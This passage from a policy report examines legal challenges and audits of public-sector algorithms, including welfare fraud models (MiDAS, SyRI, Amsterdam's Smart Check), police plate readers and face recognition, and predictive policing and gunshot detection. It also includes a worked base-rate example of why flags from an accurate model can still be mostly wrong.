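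Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't show. In Michigan, a finding of fraud could add a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. A person who had supposedly received $2,000 too much could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had also made many mistakes in the cases they handled, though at a lower rate.

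Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, arguing that the state had taken their property without due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to respond. The agency stopped making automated fraud findings four months later. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review old cases and refund people it had wrongly penalised.

Getting damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman, a claimant, led a class action that began in the state courts in September 2015. Michigan argued that the claimants had sued too late, and that nobody could claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the timing argument in 2019 and, in a 4–3 decision in 2022, allowed claims for damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in early 2024.

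### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) looked for signs of benefit, tax or labour fraud but did not send out bills. Municipalities and national agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to search a particular area. The law allowed the ministry to link 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts and benefits. An intermediary replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The ministry then identified the people or addresses the model had flagged, and its analysts decided which to report for investigation. A report could stay on file for two years.

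Parliament approved the legal basis for SyRI in 2014. Civil liberties organisations and two well-known writers sued in 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them. They challenged the legislation itself, so they didn't have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Their challenge relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but allows a government to interfere with it if the interference has a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and a good enough reason for the amount of intrusion.

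In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague declared the relevant provisions of the legislation invalid because the legislation didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and people's privacy. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it.

Secrecy was central to this conclusion. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The ministry also didn't tell residents that it was analysing their data, or inform those it had flagged. The state had to justify the intrusion, but without details of the model, the court couldn't check how it worked or whether it singled out people because they were poor or had a migrant background. That was a serious worry because the ministry had used SyRI only in disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

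The government's concern about people gaming the system had some basis, since a tax office that publishes its exact audit threshold will receive many returns just below it. But the government could have shown the model to the judges or an independent auditor without publishing it. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

SyRI was separate from the system behind the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021, though some accounts treat it as the cause. The tax authority ran childcare benefits under different laws and with its own risk model, and the SyRI judgment didn't concern them.

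The Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications so that staff could check the riskiest ones. For several years, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection regulator later found discriminatory. Officials made the decisions that followed, and they applied a harsh rule. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't document a €300 payment could owe the full €10,000. Officials often refused a payment plan to anyone they had labelled a deliberate cheat.

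The model influenced which parents were checked, but it didn't create the rule that imposed a ruinous penalty on anyone with a missing receipt. Better software would have spared some innocent parents a check but left that penalty in place.

The courts made matters worse for years. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule and rejected appeals from parents it was supposed to protect. In October 2019, it decided that the law had always allowed a more proportionate approach.

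Journalists and politicians did more. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws investigated, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, a report that blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the judges. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte won the election and stayed in office.

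The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Tens of thousands have qualified, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses, and some had lost homes or marriages by then.

### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Two American states used formulas to decide how much help disabled people received from Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Neither state accused anyone of fraud, but claimants again couldn't find out why their support had shrunk.

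Idaho used a formula to cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, and at first called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch sued in 2012 and obtained the spreadsheet containing it. Experts found that the state had built the formula from a small and unreliable set of past records. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that it was too arbitrary to satisfy due process.

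The claimants' side spent more than $40,000 on experts and about 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, roughly a year's work for one lawyer. Few people with disabilities could have paid for that, and few private firms would have taken the case in the hope of restoring a care budget.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set home care hours, and many people lost hours of care each week. Legal Aid of Arkansas found that the software had left out or mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. But a state judge stopped the system in 2018 because officials hadn't given the public proper notice of the new rule. Challenging the lack of notice was quicker than proving the algorithm unfair, but the result was less durable because a state can give notice and try again.

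A later Arkansas system monitored carers through an app with optional location tracking. Bednarz and Zalnieriute write that the app registered a breach if a carer left the property to run an errand or accompany the person they were looking after. Federal law required some automated checking, but Arkansas chose an inflexible design and, unlike Virginia, didn't use the available exemptions.

### Whether courts work but arrive late

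| System | Time in use | How it ended | Legal ground | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over four years | Government conceded a test case | No basis in social security law | Refunds, then A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Just under two years | Agency stopped during a lawsuit | Due process | Refunds, then $20 million |
| SyRI | Over five years | Judgment | Privacy | None |
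| Idaho budget formula | About five years | Judgment | Due process | A promise of a new formula |
| Arkansas care algorithm | Over two years | Judgment | No proper public notice | New assessments for some claimants |

Courts intervened late in all five cases, but the lawsuits were often quick. Robodebt ran for more than three years before Victoria Legal Aid sued, and for less than one year afterwards. Michigan stopped making automated fraud findings within four months of being sued. Most of the delay came before the lawsuits, while people worked out what was happening to them and looked for someone to take the case.

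Money explains much of that delay. Amato would have been foolish to pay for a Federal Court case over A$2,754, and she risked paying the government's costs if she lost. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the class action unless Gordon Legal had worked without a guaranteed fee and promised to cover the claimants if they lost. An agency that sends out 433,000 debts of about A$4,000 each is fairly safe from individual lawsuits, even if all the debts are unlawful.

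Legal action contributed to the end of 19 of the 61 paused or cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues studied. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed in 31 cases, and criticism or protest from civil society in 26. These categories overlap. The sample contains only systems that agencies gave up, so it can't show how often lawsuits succeed, but it does suggest that legal action ends systems less often than officials' doubts or civil society opposition do.

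Lawsuits seem to work best when the same flaw affects everyone. One case could settle, for hundreds of thousands of people, whether averaging was a lawful basis for a debt. The Dutch childcare parents also faced a common rule, but the judges thought the law required it. A court can stop an agency from exceeding the law much more easily than it can protect people from a harsh law, or from one that judges have misread.

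The Royal Commission's recommendations would make such cases easier to bring. The Commission recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit these systems. If these measures had been in place, the Idaho claimants could have avoided the fight over the spreadsheet, and people affected by Robodebt could have challenged income averaging in the scheme's first year.

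Redress depends on records as well as law. Australia could refund people because Centrelink had records of whom it had billed and how much they had paid. The people SyRI flagged had no bill to dispute, and the ministry hadn't told them they were flagged. Someone who lost a benefit after an investigation may still not know that a risk model prompted the investigation.

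## Court challenges to police surveillance

Most American court challenges to police surveillance come from criminal defendants, who learn of the surveillance when prosecutors present the evidence and then ask the judge to exclude it. Other people whose movements police have looked up usually have nothing to show a judge, unlike the people billed under Robodebt, who had letters. Getting a court to stop the surveillance itself is much harder than asking it to exclude evidence.

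### When looking someone up counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Since the late 1960s, the Supreme Court has mainly defined a search as police intruding on something a person could reasonably expect to keep private. Police normally need a warrant for a search, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't limit them if what they do isn't a search, so an officer can look up a stranger's car out of curiosity.

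Two older rules favoured the police. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden radio transmitter to follow suspected drug makers from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, since anyone could watch them. The other rule, the third-party doctrine, removes protection from information that people voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. Neither rule exposed many people to surveillance when tailing a single car took several officers.

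In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that police had conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his carrier without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a phone goes almost everywhere its owner does, and that stored records let police retrace the movements of someone they didn't suspect at the time. He also reasoned that people don't meaningfully choose to share their location by carrying a phone. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search, but didn't decide whether the same was true for shorter periods.

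*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with a much shorter period. In 2019, a robber took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to search its users' location histories for phones near the building. Google first handed over anonymous data on 19 accounts. Police chose nine and received two hours of movements for each, then asked for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

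The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the police had a warrant, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether it was valid. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged that court to find it too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

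### Two plate reader rulings in two days

License plate readers resemble the surveillance in both lines of cases. They photograph cars on public roads, where drivers have no protection under *Knotts*, but they also give police a searchable record of where people have been, including people nobody suspected, which was one of the main worries in *Carpenter*.

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with a California plate and searched for it in Flock's national database, which showed about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) says he had first seen her change lanes without signalling. According to Reason,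 he hadn't yet witnessed any violation when he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the database search.

On 1 October, in *United States v. Kyle*, federal judge Sara Hill held that the database query was an unconstitutional search and excluded the drugs. She acknowledged that plate readers record less detail than phones do, but wrote that the Supreme Court had protected phone location records even though phones also move around in public. She objected to police passively cataloguing people's whereabouts over an extended period and then using the catalogue for any purpose they liked.

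A day later, California judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's network of more than 500 plate readers. Two nonprofits had argued that searching the data without a warrant violated the state constitution. El-Hajj followed an earlier California appeals decision that drivers can't expect privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). He ruled on a demurrer, a motion to dismiss a case because the plaintiffs would lose even if all their factual claims were true, so the nonprofits never got to present evidence about how police used the data.

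The two decisions don't formally conflict, because Hill applied the federal constitution to one deputy's search for one car, while El-Hajj applied California's constitution to a whole city's practice. Nishar and Crocker (2026), who support the nonprofits, object in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that El-Hajj ignored what the Supreme Court has said about collecting location data over time. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reports that an appeal is under way. The Institute for Justice is separately suing San Jose in federal court.

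### Norfolk and the number of sightings

The Institute for Justice's older case is against Norfolk, Virginia, which has more than 170 Flock cameras. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued in 2024 to stop police from using the cameras without a warrant. The judge let the suit proceed in 2025, but ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. He thought it was hard to say when a camera network would go too far, but his answer for Norfolk was "not today" (WHRO, 2026). The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, and filed their opening brief in April (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026, *Opening Brief of Appellants*). The appeal was still pending in October.

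Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) explains that the Norfolk judge found that no search had occurred because the cameras didn't capture the whole of anyone's movements. The amount of data doesn't explain why he and Hill disagreed.

| Case | Records | Period | Rough average per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | 12,898 phone locations | 127 days | 100 | Yes |
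| *Kyle* | About 50 plate sightings | One month | Under 2 | Yes |
| Norfolk | 475 photographs of Schmidt's car | Four and a half months | 3.5 | No |

Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt about twice as often as Flock's whole national network photographed Kyle. Kyle's sightings showed a long journey across several states. The routine that Schmidt's sightings showed within one city is arguably more private, since a routine can show where someone works, worships or spends the night.

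Flock argues that its cameras are fundamentally different from continuous location logging because they take still images at fixed points (Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, 2025). Most judges have agreed. In October 2025 a Virginia appeals court reversed a trial judge who had excluded Norfolk plate reader evidence. Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* counted two federal appeals courts, twenty federal district courts and four state appellate courts as agreeing with the company.

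All of those rulings came before *Chatrie*, which weakened the argument that only long-term tracking counts. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) treats recent cases as a sign that warrantless use is unconstitutional. That looks premature, because two weeks later *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reported that Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, had considered and rejected Hill's reasoning. Lewis wrote that a plate reader gives only a "snapshot", and that he couldn't rule on what Flock might be able to do in future.

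The Fifth Circuit appeals court may settle the matter for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi first. On 5 October it heard the case of Charles Brownlee, who is serving 60 years for armed robbery. Police connected him to five robberies around Dallas by using Flock data to build what they called a "pattern of life" (Runnels, 2026, in *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*).

### Baltimore's surveillance plane

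The Fourth Circuit has already ruled against a more powerful tracking system. From May to October 2020, a private company funded by philanthropists flew planes over Baltimore for the city's police. In good weather, the planes photographed about 90 percent of the city every second for around twelve hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but after a shooting, analysts could follow the dots to and from the scene, then use street cameras and plate readers to identify the people.

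Community activists sued before the flights began and lost twice. The full Fourth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, but the city cancelled the contract in February 2021, under a new mayor who had opposed the planes. The company deleted most of the images, but police had kept some for their investigations, so the court ruled that the dispute was still live.

In June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 that looking at the data from Baltimore's surveillance planes was a search and that police had needed a warrant. The planes had stopped flying almost eight months earlier, but the ruling made it harder for Baltimore, or any other city in the circuit, to start another such programme.

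The Baltimore ruling also matters for the Norfolk case. Baltimore had argued that its planes couldn't track anyone for long, since they didn't fly at night and lost people who went indoors. The majority replied that police could combine the fragments of footage with other information to identify people and reconstruct their habits. Schmidt's lawyers can make the same argument about the 475 photographs, though police would have to reconstruct much more from cameras at scattered junctions than from a plane that films a whole journey.

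### Bridges and face recognition in Wales

British courts, like the Dutch court in the SyRI case, allow a government to interfere with private life if it has a clear legal basis and a good enough reason. Judges can therefore accept a technology and still reject the rules for using it.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, once while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest against an arms fair in 2018. The force was using live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. If there was no match, it deleted the person's data almost immediately. Bridges lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the deployments unlawful for three reasons:

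- The force's policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- Its data protection assessment was inadequate, because it wrongly assumed that the scanning didn't infringe people's right to privacy.
- It had not done enough to check whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, as its legal duty to consider equality required. The judges didn't find that the software was actually biased.

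Bridges also argued, unsuccessfully, that the scanning was disproportionate. The court thought that the effect on him was negligible and that scanning thousands of other people didn't make it any greater. This is the weakest part of the judgment. The police justify scanning a crowd by its benefit to the public as a whole, so it seems odd to measure the harm to each person separately. By contrast, the American judges who ruled against tracking systems worried most about how many people the systems covered.

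The court ruled for Bridges but also set out what the police needed to fix. The force did not appeal. It revised its policies, commissioned tests of the software with London's Metropolitan Police and resumed using it. Other British forces later adopted the technology.

### What each kind of ruling changes

| Kind of ruling | Example | What police have to change | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
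| Forbids a practice | Baltimore's plane | Stop using the data without a warrant | Less intrusive systems |
| Demands better rules | *Bridges* | Narrow their policies and test for bias | The same cameras and software |
| Excludes evidence | *Kyle* | Nothing, outside that prosecution | The database and access to it |

Excluding evidence limits the surveillance system the least. Hill's ruling kept prosecutors from using the drugs found in Kyle's car, but it didn't order the sheriff to stop searching Flock, and other judges don't have to follow it. An Oklahoma state court had already excluded plate scanner evidence in 2024. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024) quotes a legislator who expected many more such decisions and believed that state law already prohibited the scanning. Less than two years later, Alaniz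 could still search for a car on the grounds that it came from California.

Defendants who win the constitutional argument don't always benefit. Timothy Carpenter's conviction stood because an appeals court found that police had relied in good faith on the law in force when they got his records. Excluding evidence also can't deter officers who aren't gathering it for a trial, such as the ones who used plate readers to follow former girlfriends.

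A warrant requirement would do more to prevent that kind of misuse, since the officer would have to invent a crime and persuade a judge of it. It would not stop the cameras from recording everyone.

### Why councils have moved faster than judges

The Norfolk drivers sued in 2024 and were still waiting for the Fourth Circuit to rule two years later. Since the start of 2025, 284 local governments have ended plate reader contracts. Shelby Leighton, a lawyer who campaigned against the cameras in South Portland, Maine, told Ludwig (2026) that the legal system can't keep up with the technology and often steps in only after police have collected the data.

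A council can cancel a plate-reader contract because it distrusts the supplier, wants the money for something else or is tired of complaints. A judge needs a legal principle that will also work in the next case. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argues in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* that such a principle is hard to find for plate readers. If the rule depended on how many cameras a town had, police would install just fewer than the limit. If it depended on combining data from different cameras, judges would struggle to say how much combining was too much, since connecting facts is ordinary detective work. Kerr expects some courts to treat every query as a search and others to treat none as one. Legislators, by contrast, could require a warrant for data more than three days old without having to justify the number.

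The people bringing the cases also matter. Councils heard from residents who had done nothing wrong and from women whom police officers had stalked. Judges have mostly heard from defendants like Brownlee, or the man in Alabama, whom prosecutors accuse of transporting a minor across state lines for sex. Ruling for them may mean excluding strong evidence of a serious crime.

Court cases have still had some influence on local politics. Neenah, Wisconsin, stopped funding its cameras after people raised Fourth Amendment concerns, and South Lyon, Michigan, cancelled after studying the legal implications, according to the Institute for Justice.

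A court victory would also reach much further than a council vote. A city that cancels its contract can't protect its residents from cameras in the next town. If the Fourth Circuit required warrants for plate reader searches, the rule would apply to police throughout Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, including in cities that chose to keep their cameras.

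## Audits that showed a tool did not work

Judges deciding whether police may use a tool seldom need to consider whether it works. An audit can end a legal programme by showing the officials who pay for it how little they get in return. Doubts about effectiveness contributed to the decision in about half of the paused or cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues studied.

An auditor first needs the power to demand records, because agencies and suppliers rarely volunteer figures that make their tools look bad. The auditor must then choose an outcome to measure, such as crimes prevented or guns found, and something to compare it with. A 5 percent fall in crime is little evidence that a tool works if crime also fell 5 percent on streets without it. Most auditors can only advise, so even a damning result changes nothing until someone who controls the programme acts on it.

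### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police began using two prediction programmes in 2011. Operation LASER picked out people and places connected to gun and gang violence. PredPol, a commercial product, used ten years of crime records, but no information about individuals, to forecast where thieves would steal or break into cars over the next 12 hours.

LASER ranked people by points. A person got five points each for belonging to a gang, being on parole or probation, having a past arrest with a handgun and having a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each "quality" contact with police in the past two years. From 2017, every recent arrest for a violent crime added five points, even without a conviction. Each police area listed its 12 highest scorers as "chronic offenders". Officers could then write to them, knock on their doors or check that they were complying with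 parole.

Pressure from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California led to the audit. In July 2018 both groups spoke at a special meeting of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department. Police areas were soon told to stop entering names in the offender database, and in August the commission ordered its inspector general to review both programmes. Because he worked for the commission, he could examine the databases directly.

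*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes a scoring system that many officers ignored. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Two of the eight areas reviewers visited didn't use points, and five picked people based on informal referrals from colleagues. Among people with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one recent arrest for violent crime. When officers went to check on a listed person, they failed to find them about 70 percent of the time.

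The records for places were not much better. The department measured the hours that patrol cars spent in each LASER zone, which it called "dosage". Three zones contained police stations, so the system counted cars parked there as a police presence. These cars may have accounted for up to a third of the hours recorded in 2018. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones that year and by 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven police areas and the same or worse in six.

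The research firm that had helped design LASER, and received about $413,000 for its work, had earlier reported far more impressive results. It said homicides in Newton, the first area to use the programme, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but homicides in a single area can change a lot from one year to the next.

PredPol had stronger evidence in its favor. In a field trial in three Los Angeles areas, crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those police analysts chose. Patrols that followed the software cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction from patrols that followed the analysts. But founders of the company co-wrote the study, and the Inspector General couldn't confirm the benefit in everyday use. One tracking system recorded officers in the Devonshire area spending 3,877 hours in PredPol locations during 2018, while another recorded 901.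 In January 2019, about 74 percent of visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past.

The Inspector General asked for written rules, better data, a way for people to appeal against being listed, and independent evaluations, but he did not recommend ending either programme. The police chief, Michel Moore, went further with LASER. Police Magazine (2019) reported that in April 2019, after criticism in the audit and from privacy groups, he said he would scrap the list of offenders. The department also promised to rework its policing of high-crime areas, according to Courthouse News.

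The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020) attributes LASER's end to concerns that it unfairly targeted Black and Latino communities. The audit had not established that it did. It found that 53 percent of active chronic offenders were Latino and 31 percent Black, close to these groups' shares of arrests for violent crime. But arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so the comparison can't rule out bias. The audit's evidence of disorder in the program was probably easier for a police chief to accept than campaigners' objection about race.

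PredPol lasted longer. In October 2019 the department adjusted it, and Moore told the commission he disagreed with critics who thought it unfairly targeted minority neighbourhoods, Government Technology reported. He ended it in April 2020, saying the department couldn't afford it during the pandemic, although the department had been getting the software free a year earlier.

### ShotSpotter in Chicago

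ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. Software flags a possible gunshot and estimates its location from when the sound reached several microphones. An employee of the supplier then listens to the recording, and police go to the scene if the employee thinks it was a shot. In 2018, Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract covering 12 police districts.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined the outcomes of all 50,176 alerts that sent out police between January 2020 and May 2021. Police reported evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, which was 9.1 percent of all the alerts and 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. At the contract's price, the city paid roughly $3,400 for each alert that led to such evidence.

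Investigators could connect only 1,056 alerts to a documented stop of a person on the street, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. The investigators also found that ShotSpotter affected stops unrelated to any particular alert. In a sample of 72 reports, ten officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for a stop or search. In one case, a man gave passing officers the middle finger. They noticed something heavy in his pocket and decided it could be a gun, partly because of the area's many alerts. They searched him and found no weapon.

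*Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, by ShotSpotter's supplier, SoundThinking, replies that the Inspector General audited how police used the tool, not whether it works, and had incomplete data. But even if police had found evidence of a gun crime after all 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, about three-quarters of all alerts would still have led to none.

The supplier argues more convincingly that an alert can be correct even if police find no evidence, because a gunman can drive away and officers can miss a shell casing in the dark. The audit also didn't compare alerts with emergency calls, which might lead to evidence just as rarely. A Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, found that residents reported only 12.4 percent of shootings to the police, which suggests that sensors detect many that nobody reports. But the researchers used ShotSpotter's data to count the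 shootings, so any false alerts would have made that percentage too low.

In St. Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by about 80 percent after the city installed gunshot sensors, but researchers found no significant fall in crime that they could attribute to the sensors. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. A city could still value the system for getting help to wounded people sooner, which these results don't measure.

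Chicago's Inspector General concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate ShotSpotter's value to police, and that poor record-keeping might be part of the reason. He made no recommendations. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* quotes his office's view that the police should be able to demonstrate a benefit if they wanted to keep investing. Under that standard, poor records weaken the case for keeping a tool, whereas they would help protect it if critics had to prove that it failed.

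The audit also came eight months after the city had extended the contract in December 2020, so the city didn't have to decide on it again until 2023. Opposition had meanwhile grown because an officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert in March 2021 chased and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. Someone had fired a gun, so the alert was accurate. People who blamed the system for his death were objecting to what happens when armed officers rush to a scene, which more accurate detection wouldn't change.

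Brandon Johnson promised to drop ShotSpotter when he ran for mayor in 2023. In February 2024 he announced that the city would not renew the contract, and the city shut the system off that September, although a majority of the city council wanted to keep it. Opponents took their best-known number from the audit, but the city did not act on it until after voters elected Johnson, about two years later.

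### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tested its own tool before relying on it. The city's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which benefit applications to investigate. The department hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

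The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It gave each applicant a score, and anyone who scored above 0.56 was referred to an investigator. Its designers chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score.

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud algorithm on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended heavily on how fairness was defined. These figures are for the original model and are rounded from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

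| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

By the second measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the others it was harder on everyone else. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. To correct the imbalance, the designers changed the weight of past cases in training. They gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had made a serious error and more to cases where such an applicant had done nothing wrong, and they did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap on the old applications.

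The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, using it only for advice. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application before anyone investigated it, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

Accounts differ on whether caseworkers independently screened the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a parallel human review, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model's results only with caseworkers' results from earlier months.

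The pilot failed on both its aims. Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be justified as theirs. The bias also came back in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

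Smart Check is the clearest of these cases, because the city had defined success in advance and the official who received the results could end the project himself. Politics still affected the decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

### Why an accurate flag can be mostly wrong

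In March 2022, before the pilot, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. It argued, among other things, that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 30 of them are cheating. A model catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest applicants. It therefore flags 27 cheats and 97 honest people, so 78 percent of its 124 flags are wrong.

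In general, if *p* is the share of people who offend (the base rate), *s* the share of offenders the model catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same model, the answer changes a great deal with the base rate:

| Offenders per 1,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
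|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 97 | 22% |
| 70 | 63 | 93 | 40% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The training data helps explain the pilot's results. Investigators had judged more than half of the cases in it worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. A cut-off score that suits the first group will flag far too many people in the second. Lighthouse Reports thinks Amsterdam's cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, though the bias would have been harder to fix.

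The formula also shows why the city couldn't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. If 3 percent of one group and 7 percent of another should be flagged, a model with the same error rates for both will be wrong in 78 percent of its flags for the first group and 60 percent for the second. The city could make the flags equally reliable only by accepting different error rates for the two groups.

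A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the first row of the table, a flagged applicant is about seven times as likely to be cheating as the average applicant. Such a flag may be worth using if it leads someone to reread a form. It is much harder to justify if it leads to a home visit, or sends armed officers to a street where they expect to find a gunman.

### When the tool improves

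Rejecting a tool because it doesn't work leaves room for a later version that might. Chicago installed gunshot detectors alongside police cameras in 2003 and later judged them too expensive and ineffective. In 2012 the police superintendent, Garry McCarthy, brought in ShotSpotter, saying the technology had improved "dramatically".

An audit can also help a programme survive by identifying what to fix. Before the Inspector General in Los Angeles had finished his review, the police were planning a revised offender programme with narrower criteria and a right of appeal. Bias may be harder to fix than inaccuracy. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it only shows up once it has happened.

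Some opponents of Smart Check would have rejected it even if it had worked perfectly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it was illegitimate to use people's past data to judge what they would do next. The Participation Council objected that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Other benefit recipients seem to agree. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that offering them a right of appeal raised their trust in AI decisions only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of such decisions.

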